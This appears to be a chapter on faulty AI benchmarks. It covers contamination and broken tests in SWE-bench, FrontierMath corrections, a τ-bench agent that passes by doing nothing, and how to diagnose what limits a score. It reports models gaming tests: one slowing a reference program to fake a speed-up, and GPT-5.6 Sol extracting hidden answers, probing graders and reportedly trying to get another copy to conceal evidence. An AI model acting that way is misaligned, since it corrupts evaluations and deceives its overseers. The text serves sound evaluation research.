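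Brand and Denain had put the share of faulty problems much lower in June 2025, at 5% to 10% of the benchmark. They examined by hand 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading entries had solved, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. That is lower than OpenAI's 59.4%, even though problems that all five entries failed would probably include more faulty ones. The difference therefore probably comes from how the reviewers judged, since it is partly a matter of opinion whether a requirement is unstated or just obvious to anyone who knows the project.

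### A ceiling near 84%

If the tests for the 82 faulty problems rejected every correct patch, a perfect programmer who knew only the issue and the old code would score

$$\frac{500 - 82}{500} = 83.6\%.$$

Early in 2026 the leading models seemed to be approaching this limit. In April, Anthropic listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 80.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 80.6%. But in the same table it listed the new Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9%, and in June it reported 88.6% for Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for Mythos 5.

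Even if all of a model's failures were on faulty problems, a score above 83.6% means that it passed some of them. The last column gives the smallest number that fits each score:

| Model | Score | Problems failed | Faulty problems passed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 96 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 57 | 25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 30.5 | 51.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 22.5 | 59.5 |

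(The halves arise because Anthropic averages five runs.) On OpenAI's count, Mythos 5 passed at least 73% of the faulty problems.

One explanation is that many of these problems are unfair but not impossible. OpenAI says that many valid patches fail the pylint tests, but accepts that some models might think of adding the `get_annotation` function. The name is a natural one for a function that reads annotations, and a model that has learned a project's conventions may often choose the same names as its programmers. A model is less likely to pass the wide tests by luck, because it would have to fix faults that nobody had mentioned. Even if Mythos 5 passed all the other faulty problems, it must have passed three or four with wide tests. It might have noticed the extra faults while reading the code.

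The engineers may also have judged too harshly. Brand and Denain's estimate of 5% to 10% would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%, and Mythos 5 scores slightly above even that range.

The remaining explanation is contamination. A narrow test is no obstacle to a model that remembers the name the test requires.

### Evidence that models had seen the answers

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own model GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. If those 31 are among the 82, GPT-5.2 could have scored up to about 90%. One of the 31 comes from the web framework Django. Its tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which isn't clearly specified in the issue. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

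GPT-5.2 could have learned this without training on SWE-bench Verified, because Django's release notes describe the change. Training on a project's public history gives a model an advantage that no programmer had at the time of the issue, because that history includes later changes to the project. The model has this advantage even if its developers carefully removed the benchmark from the training data.

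OpenAI then looked for contamination in GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each problem, GPT-5 received the description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to draw out what the model being tested had memorized. A judge model rated how much that model revealed. In the strongest cases of contamination, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't leaked the answer.

Of the three examples that OpenAI printed, Claude's is the least convincing. Gemini received only a problem's identification number and returned the substance of the issue and the gold patch. GPT-5.2 received the number and part of the issue, which concerned logging in without a username, and its answer included a detail of the repair that the hint didn't mention, that it also covered a missing password. Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code that a gold patch had deleted. But those lines were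 in the old code, which every model can read during the test, and the question had already described what they did. Claude's training data clearly included the project, but the example is weak evidence that it included the repair.

OpenAI concludes that all the models had seen at least some problems and solutions in training. It also says that models did better on problems they had seen, but not how much better, or how many of the 500 problems showed strong contamination, so readers can't estimate how many points contamination adds.

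Anthropic tried to measure the effect on its own scores. *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of the Mythos Preview evaluation, explains that a Claude model compared each patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability that the patch was memorised. The Claude model looked for identical code and distinctive comments, and ignored similarities that any competent solution would share. Anthropic then recalculated the scores without the suspicious patches, using stricter and looser cut-offs. Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead over the comparison models at every cut-off.

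This is decent evidence that Mythos Preview wasn't just copying whole repairs, but weaker evidence about the faulty problems, where a model may need to remember only one name to pass a narrow test. If it remembered `get_annotation` and wrote the function in its own way, the patch could look original. The comparison also concerns Mythos Preview's lead over other models, which may have been contaminated too.

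Answers can also leak during the test. A project's version history records every change, so a model can look up the fix a human wrote if the tester leaves the later history in place. To prevent this, Epoch AI deletes all history after the date of the issue and blocks network access.

### Fewer leaks and more broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI. OpenAI had found less contamination in the new test, and none of the models it examined could reproduce a complete gold patch. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also moved its dashboard to SWE-bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the test's public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages.

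The next day, a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit in which Claude analysed 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common fault was tests that were too lenient. One task asks for a website to let people register with an invitation alone, without giving an email address, but both of its tests supply one. In another, the project's programmers had mistakenly made "is not one of" behave like "is one of" and corrected this later. The task uses the tests from before the correction, so a patch must reproduce the mistake to pass.

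OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro and published the results in July as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and examining failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision on each. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all tasks). Five engineers also reviewed every flagged task, and their judgements put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

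The best published score had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A reader might conclude that a test with 30% of its tasks broken should stop at 70%, but some of the faults raise scores:

| Fault | Usual effect on the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require an unstated way of writing the solution | lowers it | the name `get_annotation` |
| Tests check work that the description leaves out | lowers it | two extra faults in sympy |
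| The description contradicts the tests | lowers it | one space in the description, two in the test |
| Tests check too little | raises it | registration without an email address |
| The model saw the solution in training | raises it | `edit_only` in Django |
| The model can look up the solution during the test | raises it | later version history |

The example with the spaces comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

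OpenAI's figures allow a rough correction for lenient tests, which were the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. Subtracting these from the broken tasks leaves 23.3% and 24.7% of all tasks with faults that should lower the score, so the ceiling would be about 77% or 75%. The correction is rough because one task can have several faults. The two reviews differed by nearly seven percentage points before it and by less than two after it.

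A score of 80.3% is still above that ceiling. A model with that score fails about 144 tasks, but the two reviews imply that about 170 or 180 tasks have faults that lower scores. The model must have passed at least 26 to 36 of those faulty tasks, either by guessing, by remembering the answers, or because the tests were less strict than the reviewers thought.

OpenAI may have undercounted lenient tests. Its filter relied partly on failed attempts, and nobody reviewed the 445 tasks it didn't flag. The LessWrong audit avoided this selection bias by using a random sample, but its author had developed the method mainly to find lenient tests.

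### Who ran the audits and what they had to gain

OpenAI competes with the companies whose models it tests. In July it withdrew its support for a benchmark on which a competitor was far ahead. In June, Anthropic had listed Mythos 5 at 80.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 58.6%. OpenAI cites a score of 80.3% without naming the model, but the figure matches the one Anthropic listed for Mythos 5.

This is a reason to check the findings, but other people had already found similar faults. The LessWrong post came out months before OpenAI's second audit. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro in mid-June because some models had copied solutions from version histories. OpenAI was also criticising its own work in both audits, since it had created SWE-bench Verified and told others to use SWE-bench Pro.

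Neither OpenAI's account nor The Decoder's includes a response from Scale AI. A commenter on the LessWrong post checked all the public tasks, judged 15% to 24% of them unsolvable, and reported this in the benchmark's code repository, but got no reply.

Anthropic continued to publish scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and its models led on both. In April it said that SWE-bench Pro's solutions had not leaked publicly, and in June it described the leakage as "reduced". It still said that human engineers considered the SWE-bench Verified problems solvable, four months after OpenAI's engineers had said that 82 of them were not.

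It is unclear whether the faults changed the order of the models. When SWE-bench Pro was replaced with DeepSWE in Artificial Analysis's combined index, GPT-5.5 running in Codex rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code, which had 73. But Anthropic reports the same order as on SWE-bench Pro for the Diamond subset of FrontierCode, a set of tasks written by the maintainers of the projects. Claude Fable 5 solved 30.2% of the subset, Opus 4.8 solved 14.5% and GPT-5.5 solved 6.4%. These comparisons used different harnesses, and that alone can change the order of two models.

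### Correcting FrontierMath instead of retiring it

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians and keeps mostly private. A program compares the model's answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression, with a stored answer. This avoids narrow tests, because the model can use any method to reach the right answer. But if the stored answer is wrong, the program marks every correct answer as wrong.

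In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then checked them, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported on 12 June that 42% of the problems had errors. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news summary from Backlist, reports that the corrections generally raised scores and left the rankings much the same. This would be expected if most of the errors were in the answer key, because every model that solved such a problem correctly would be marked wrong, and a model is unlikely to reach the same wrong number by accident. On SWE-bench Verified, a model's result on a faulty problem depends on memorisation or guesswork, so the faults can favour one model over another.

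Old and new FrontierMath scores are not comparable, especially on Tier 4, the hardest part. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected and 7 removed problems, which leaves 43 of the original 50. Suppose a model got credit for 20 of the 50 problems, or 40%, and its answers to six of the corrected problems were right but had been marked wrong. If none of the 20 problems was removed, the same answers would now score 26 out of 43, or 60%.

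OpenAI also has an interest here, since it funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Keeping the problems private therefore doesn't protect them equally from every company. Still, Epoch AI could fix a wrong answer by replacing it. Fixing a coding task is much harder, because it requires new tests that accept every correct solution and no incorrect ones.

### How faulty items hide progress near the top

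As on CORE-Bench, faulty items matter more as scores rise, because they make up a growing share of the remaining failures. Let $f$ be the share of faulty problems, $a$ the model's success rate on the sound ones and $q$ its success rate on the faulty ones. Its score is then

$$S = (1-f)\,a + f\,q.$$

By OpenAI's count, $f$ is 0.164 for SWE-bench Verified. If no model can pass a faulty problem, so that $q = 0$, the rise in the best score from 74.9% to 80.9% means that the success rate on the sound problems rose from 89.6% to 96.8%. The failure rate on those problems fell by more than two-thirds, from 10.4% to 3.2%, while the published failure rate fell by about a quarter. The apparent slowdown could therefore have been rapid progress on the few sound problems still unsolved.

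However, GPT-5.2 had evidently passed some of the faulty problems, so the same scores are consistent with more failures on the sound ones. A difference in $q$ can even reverse a ranking. A model that solves 99% of the sound problems and none of the faulty ones scores 82.8%. A model that solves 90% of the sound problems, but passes 60% of the faulty ones because it remembers what the tests require, scores 85.1%.

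The problem becomes worse when people convert scores into other measures. A commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had a method for converting SWE-bench Verified scores into time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The rise from Opus 4.6's 80.8% to Mythos Preview's 93.9% increased the estimate from 6 hours to 34.4 hours. The commenter had never published the method because the benchmark seemed to have an unknown ceiling well below 100%. A model at 93.9% has solved nearly every problem it fairly could if the true ceiling is 95%, but it still fails about one solvable problem in sixteen if the ceiling is 100%.

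## Agent tests that count undone work as success

An agent can pass much of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, without doing anything, whereas SWE-bench Verified at least requires a model to submit a patch. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returns immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35.2% passed by GPT-4o, the best model in the original τ-bench results.

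### Why silence counts as a refusal

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built the test around two imaginary businesses, an airline and an online shop. A language model plays the customer. The agent talks to the customer, looks up records, and can change the database with tools that book or cancel a flight, for example. It also has a policy document with the company's rules. When the conversation ends, the grader calculates

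$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}.$$

The first factor is 1 if the database ends up exactly as it should, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every piece of text the task requires, such as a price. Some tasks require no text, so their scores depend only on the database.

In some airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, checks the rules and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that never replies also leaves it unchanged, so the grader passes both. This affects 19 of the 50 airline tasks but only about 7 of the 115 shop tasks, where the agent that did nothing scored 6%. Agents can also transfer the customer to a human, which doesn't change the database either, so an agent that transferred everybody would presumably also score 38%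 on the airline tasks.

Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that replies with the entire contents of the database. It scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the shop tasks, because the grader checks whether the required text appears anywhere in the agent's messages.

Yao and colleagues warn that their grader could pass a bad conversation. For example, an agent might return an item without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the rules but produces the right database. They seem to have missed the do-nothing problem because of how they checked the tasks. They ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and re-examined those with zero or low success, which is a good way to find tasks that are unfairly hard but won't find ones that are too easy.

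### Reading a score of 50%

Suppose an agent scores 50% on the airline tasks, which means that it passes 25. The score alone doesn't reveal how many of those came from the 19 tasks that silence would have passed:

| Passed of the 19 that silence passes | Passed of the other 31 | Success rate on the other 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 6 | 19% |
| 10 | 15 | 48% |
| 0 | 25 | 81% |

The correction for lucky guesses used earlier for multiple-choice tests gives the top row, since (0.50 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38) is about 0.19. But it assumes that the agent passes all of the 38% of tasks that it could pass by staying silent. An agent that acts may fail some of them, for example by giving a refund that the rules forbid, so the 19% is a minimum. The agents in the top and bottom rows have the same score but opposite faults, and the difference would matter a great deal to an airline.

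GPT-4o evidently failed some of the 19 tasks that need no action, since its 35.2% means it passed only 17.6 tasks on average. Most likely it changed bookings that it should have left alone. This fits with an ablation in which Yao and colleagues removed the policy document. GPT-4o's airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, presumably in part because it no longer knew what to refuse. They concluded that GPT-4o uses the rules, which seems right, but an agent that does nothing scores more than three times as high as GPT-4o did without the rules.

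This problem affects the shop tasks much less. GPT-4o scored 61.2% there, and even if that included the whole 6% that an agent can pass by doing nothing, it passed about 59% of the rest. Yao and colleagues also averaged the two businesses' scores, which hides this difference. The do-nothing agent would average 22%, ahead of five of the twelve models they tested.

Doing nothing looks even better on pass^k, a measure introduced by τ-bench, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at a task. GPT-4o's score on the shop tasks fell from about 61% with one attempt to less than 25% with eight. The do-nothing agent gets the same result on a task every time, so its airline score stays at 38% for any $k$. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends τ-bench for measuring consistency, partly because comparing databases gives "unambiguous success criteria", although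 an agent that does nothing is perfectly consistent by those criteria.

According to *Divergent Paths* (2026), the successor, τ²-bench, still compares the final database and the required messages with a stored answer. An agent that does nothing would still pass any task that calls for no change and no particular message.

### Scores below the do-nothing agent's

Several newer models also scored below 38%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives airline scores for 14 models, ranging from 54% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 10% for DeepSeek R1, with GPT-5 at 30%. A reader who knew about the do-nothing agent might conclude that GPT-5 was making careless changes to bookings.

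*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) traced the low scores to a grading fault. τ-bench calculates a result only when a conversation formally ends, and the leaderboard's general-purpose harness often closed conversations without triggering that calculation. The grader received only about half of the conversations, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. If the grader received exactly half of GPT-5's conversations, the 30% score means that GPT-5 passed 60% of those. This is only an illustration, since the paper doesn't claim that the share was the same for every model, but it shows why the low scores are poor evidence of recklessness. Scores on τ-bench could also be wrong in the other direction, because an agent could pass by saying nothing.

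### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues set two requirements for a sound agent test. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the capability that the test is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has completed the task. A score measures the capability only when both links hold:

$$\text{capability} \iff \text{task completed} \iff \text{grader reports success}$$

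It's unclear whether the fault in τ-bench lies in the task or the grader. If completing the refund task means leaving the booking alone, the silent agent completes it without knowing any airline rules, so the task is invalid. If it means telling the customer that the ticket can't be refunded, the silent agent hasn't completed it, and the grader is wrong to pass it. The paper gives both answers. Its introduction uses τ-bench as an example of poor task validity, but its detailed assessment finds no fault with task validity and marks τ-bench down only on outcome validity. The fault seems to me to lie in the grader, because a customer who never gets a reply hasn't been served.

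A developer who blames the task might remove the test cases that call for a refusal. Those cases are worth keeping, because an agent that can't refuse a request is dangerous to a company. If the developer blamed the grader instead, they would keep the cases and check that the agent had looked up the ticket and explained the rule.

### What the audit found

Zhu and colleagues turned the two requirements into a checklist and added a third part on how developers report results. They identified 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI companies had used between January 2024 and March 2025 or that had won academic awards. They then assessed the ten that were open to inspection. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

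These counts mix serious faults with small ones. MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, is among the seven with flawed task validity only because its instructions don't name the versions of tools such as Python. The measured effects are more useful than the counts:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | silence passes as a refusal | a do-nothing agent scores 38% |
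| WebArena (using websites) | the grader accepts empty replies and irrelevant extra text | scores up to 5.2% too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | tests vary the numbers but not their arrangement in memory | share of correct programs 31 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) | the agent can overwrite the tests | an agent can score 100% without doing a job |
| OSWorld (using a computer), browser tasks | websites changed after the test's release | one agent's score 28 points too low |

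WebArena also uses a language model to grade some tasks. One task asks how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The stored answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive takes 8, for a total of 53, and the grader accepted it.

The OSWorld figure looks like an upper limit. Website changes had broken 13 of its 46 browser tasks (28%), and the agent would have lost 28 points only if it could otherwise have solved all 13.

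The paper's statement that τ-bench overestimates performance by 38% is true of an agent that does nothing, but it can't be true of GPT-4o, whose whole airline score was 35.2%. An agent that checks the rules and politely refuses deserves to pass, so counting that pass doesn't overestimate its performance.

Nine of the ten benchmarks were published without a score for any trivial agent. The exception, GAIA, reported results for a search engine. A do-nothing agent is about the easiest agent to run, and it would have exposed the problem in τ-bench before release.

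The checklist also helped with CVE-Bench, a benchmark Zhu had worked on that tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites. In one kind of attack, the agent has to make a database pause. The grader searched the database's log for the command that causes a pause, but the command can appear in the log without running. This inflated the measured performance by 32.5%. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which introduces a later benchmark, also used the checklist. It reports that pilot runs exposed shortcuts, which the benchmark's final rules close.

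Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have also obtained near-perfect scores on several agent benchmarks without solving the tasks. Such demonstrations show that a high score could be worthless, but not that any model on a leaderboard got its score that way.

### A speed-up from slowing the reference

Florian Brand, who diagnosed the faults in AlgoTune's ranking, tells of a case in which a model did take such a route. It had to make a program run faster than a reference version, and it got its speed-up by slowing the reference down. The grader in a test like this divides one running time by another:

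$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{t_{\text{reference}}}{t_{\text{new}}}.$$

Speed-up here is the reference program's running time divided by that of the model's program. If both take 10 seconds, the speed-up is 1. If the model makes the reference take 50 seconds, the speed-up becomes 5, even though the model's program is no faster. This is an anecdote, so it doesn't show how often models do this. To find out how much such behaviour affects a score, somebody has to review a model's attempts and decide which ones to count.

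### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR did this in June 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon isn't how long the agent can keep running.

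METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about the tests that would mark its work. The time horizon depended on what METR did with these attempts:

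| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that, by the usual rule, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. By the most generous rule, Sol can do tasks that would take a person nearly seven weeks.

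The values differ so much partly because of how a time horizon works. METR fits an S-shaped curve to a model's successes and failures. In a simple version, the chance of completing a task that takes a human $t$ hours is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and the only evidence is ten tasks of 20 hours each. The model completes three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four.

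| Treatment of the four | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 3 of 10 | 3.7 hours |
| Left out | 3 of 6 | 20 hours |
| Successes | 7 of 10 | 109 hours |

The success rate a little more than doubles, but the time horizon increases almost thirtyfold. METR's real curve uses many tasks of different lengths, but few are long. In January, METR counted 31 tasks that take a human eight hours or more, out of 228 in the suite. By METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the suite was "nearly saturated", so the estimate for a strong model depends heavily on a few long tasks.

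### Why none of the three values is robust

METR doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement of what Sol can do. Counting the attempts as successes gives a value far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The usual rule gives the most plausible value, but so many attempts are affected that it depends on which ones METR detected and classified as cheating.

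Each rule also makes an assumption about how Sol would have done without cheating. Counting the attempts as failures assumes it would have failed every one of those tasks, and counting them as successes assumes it would have completed them all. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but leaving the attempts out could still make the time horizon too long. If Sol cheated mainly when it was stuck, the excluded tasks would mostly be ones it would have failed.

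The confidence interval for the usual rule ends at 40 hours. It excludes both of the other values because, like any error bar, it accounts for chance but not for a different choice of rule.

I think 11.3 hours is the best of the three estimates for comparing Sol with earlier models, since METR applied the same rule to them. It is a poor basis for ruling out danger, because a model that cheated on a hard task might also have been able to do it honestly. METR instead based its judgment that Sol was not far beyond other leading models on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

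### The grader, the model and the rule for counting

A false pass can be evidence of different things, and cheating is only one of them. In τ-bench, it is evidence of a poorly designed grader, and fixing the grader solves the whole problem. Researchers built the do-nothing agent as a check, and a model that gives up on a refund request may pass in the same way without exploiting anything.

The score in Brand's anecdote was wrong both because the grader relied on a reference program that the model could alter and because the model altered it. Protecting the reference would correct the score, but the model would still tend to exploit similar gaps in other graders. METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so a rate measured in one harness isn't a fixed property of the model.

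METR's three calculations use the same model, attempts and list of detected cheating, so the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours comes from how METR chose to count the detected cheating. A better grader would have prevented some of it, but once it had happened, METR had to decide how to count it. By publishing all three results, METR let readers see how much depended on that decision.

Another weakness of the usual rule is that it penalises only the cheating METR detects, so a model that hides its cheating gets credit for a success. METR found Sol's misbehaviour fairly overt, but the incidents OpenAI reported to METR included attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence. If a later model shows less detected cheating and a longer time horizon, it may be more honest and more capable, or only better at hiding its cheating. METR says an ordinary test before release can't establish which,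 because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

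## How to find and report what limits a score

METR could calculate three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol because it had reviewed the model's attempts and knew which ones involved cheating. Testers can also review a model's attempts to find out what limits its score.

Suppose a company builds a test of 800 bookkeeping tasks. In each task, an AI agent gets a folder of scanned invoices and a list of payments, and has to name the one invoice that somebody paid twice. The agent can take up to 50 steps, such as opening a file or running a search. A model scores 20%, and a manager concludes that it can't do bookkeeping.

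### Seven steps for diagnosing a score

1. State the claim. "The model can't do bookkeeping" is too vague to test. "The model can't match payments to invoices, even when it can read both" is better, because it tells the testers that they have to rule out poor reading as the cause.
2. Run floor baselines, which are the scores of agents that lack the ability in question. One agent might do nothing, another might always name the largest invoice, and a third might get the payments without the folder, like the partial-input baselines for exam questions. If naming the largest invoice scores 6%, a model that scores 8% has shown very little.
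3. Confirm that each task has a solution and that the grader accepts it. A bookkeeper who hasn't seen the answers can work from the same scans. The testers then give the grader the bookkeeper's answers, written in several ways, such as "INV-0042" and "invoice 42". This checks both task validity and outcome validity.
4. Read the transcripts, the full records of what the agent did, and sort the failures by cause. Read some of the successes too, in case the agent found a shortcut.
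5. Raise one limit at a time, such as steps, tokens, time or memory, until the score stops rising. If the score improves up to 200 steps and is the same at 400, the step limit no longer matters above 200.
6. Replace a suspect step with a perfect one. Here the testers could supply accurate text for every invoice. The text mustn't do any of the later work, so it shouldn't put similar invoices next to each other.
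7. Rerun the test with the repair in place, on tasks that nobody used while looking for the cause. Removing one bottleneck often exposes another, so the testers may have to return to the transcripts.

To prepare for the last step, the testers have to set some tasks aside at the start. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping two to five items for trying things out by hand, 70% to 80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final score. For the invoice test, that could mean 5, 595 and 200 tasks. The Network regards tuning on the final items as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Suppose the testers try 20 equally good prompts on the 200 final tasks, and the model has a 20% chance of passing each task. The best of the 20 scores will be about 25% on average, just by luck.

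The Network also suggests checking that a provider is running the model properly by comparing results on the items set aside for exploration with published scores. Five items are too few for that, because a model that had dropped from 80% to 60% would get three right instead of four, on average. The tuning items would be a better choice.

### Which failures count against the model

Some failures are spurious, caused by something the testers could easily fix, such as a broken tool, while others are real failures of the ability under test. The same mistake can be either, depending on the claim. If the agent misreads a blurred total, the failure is real when the claim is about handling scanned invoices but spurious when it is about matching payments. Testers who haven't stated the claim can't sort their failures consistently.

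The Network advises testers to look for misunderstood instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals, none of which show up in an average score. When there are too many transcripts to read, a second model can scan them, but people should check a sample of its labels. NIST found that such models worked best when it gave them concrete examples of both the behaviour it was looking for and behaviour it wasn't, though it still expects people to inspect some transcripts themselves. NIST's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* recommends these tools for finding measurement problems in general, especially with agents that work on a task for a long time.

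Running each task several times also helps identify what limits a score. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Suppose both score 70%. The first always passes the same 70% of tasks and fails the rest. The second has a 70% chance of passing each task, so it passes any given task five times in a row only $0.7^5$, or 17%, of the time. The first agent's failures suggest a fixed cause, such as a faulty task, a missing tool or a skill it lacks, and testers know which tasks to examine. The second agent can evidently do every task, so testers should look for something that varies between runs.

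Sorting the errors can only suggest what limits the score. In the picture-puzzle results, blaming the earliest error in each attempt gave a different answer from blaming the last. The testers still have to change something and see whether the score moves.

### Two fixes that work only together

The transcripts of the invoice test suggest two problems. The model misreads scans, and it often runs out of steps. Fix A replaces the scans with accurate text, and fix B raises the limit to 200 steps. The testers run every combination on the 200 final tasks:

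| | 50 steps | 200 steps (fix B) |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 20% | 30% |
| Accurate text (fix A) | 25% | 80% |

With both fixes, the model finds the right invoice four times out of five. Someone who tried each fix separately would see gains of only 5 and 10 points, and the 5-point gain could easily be luck, since the margin of error on the difference is about eight points. They could understandably rule out both suspected causes and conclude that the model can't match payments to invoices.

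Adding the two gains to the baseline predicts 35%. Multiplying them, as in the model with independent steps, predicts 20% × 1.25 × 1.5, or 37.5%. Both are far too low because the two obstacles tend to occur in the same tasks. If a fix never spoils a task that the model would otherwise have solved, the four scores imply this breakdown:

| What the model needs to solve the task | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
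| Neither fix | 20% |
| Only accurate text | 5% |
| Only more steps | 10% |
| Both fixes | 45% |
| Something else | 20% |

The overlap is plausible because a thick folder has more scans to misread and takes more steps to search. The 45% is called the interaction, and it equals 80% − 25% − 30% + 20%. Readers can't calculate the interaction for OpenAI's two memory settings on ARC-AGI-3.

A large interaction also means that the effect of each fix depends on whether the other has already been applied. If the testers apply A first, A adds 5 points and B then adds 55. If they apply B first, B adds 10 and A then adds 50. A report that gives only one order will make one of the problems look trivial.

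Testers can catch such a pair by starting with both fixes in place and removing one at a time. Going back to scans lowers the score from 80% to 30%, and restoring the 50-step limit lowers it to 25%, so both fixes clearly matter. But this approach misses a problem that either of two fixes would solve alone. Suppose accurate text and a tool for enlarging the scans each solve the reading problem. With both in place, removing either one changes nothing, and the testers might decide that reading was never a problem.

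It therefore helps to add the fixes one at a time to the original set-up, and to remove them one at a time from the fully repaired set-up. With $n$ fixes, this takes $2n + 2$ runs, while testing every combination takes $2^n$. For six fixes, that is 14 runs instead of 64. This method finds both of the patterns described here, though it can miss more complicated ones.

### Checks from performance engineering

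Gregg (2018), in *Evaluating the Evaluation*, made "Why not double?" the first of seven questions for checking a benchmark. He wrote them for computer systems, but each one fits a problem found in an AI test:

| Gregg's question | A problem it could expose in an AI test |
|---|---|
| Why not double? | the one-dollar cap on AlgoTune |
| Was it tuned? | missing memory settings on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Did it break limits? | SWE-bench Verified scores above the apparent ceiling |
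| Did it error? | providers that refuse requests or cut answers short |
| Does it reproduce? | single-run scores that vary by several points |
| Does it matter? | a Terminal-Bench gain that came mostly from a handful of tasks |
| Did it even happen? | τ-bench conversations that never reached the grader |

He compares testing an untuned product to measuring a manual car's top speed in first gear. His third question is the easiest to answer from a published result because it needs only arithmetic. He has refuted many benchmarks by showing that the reported speed would require sending more data than the network could carry, sometimes ten times more.

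Performance engineers also measure one level deeper than the result they care about. In a chain of components, at least one should be busy all the time, and if none is, something unmeasured is slowing the system down. For an agent, one level deeper means recording how many steps and tokens each attempt used, which tool calls failed, how long the agent waited for replies and why it stopped. If most failed attempts in the invoice test ended at exactly 50 steps, the step limit would be a likely cause.

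Heiser, in *Systems Benchmarking Crimes*, lists misleading practices that he has met while reviewing research papers. One of them is treating a loss of output as if it were the extra cost. Suppose a change to some networking software lowers its throughput by 10%, and the processor goes from 60% busy to 100% busy. The processing cost per bit has changed by a factor of

$$\frac{1.00 / 0.90}{0.60 / 1.00} \approx 1.85,$$

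so it has risen by 85%. The idle part of the processor had absorbed most of the extra work.

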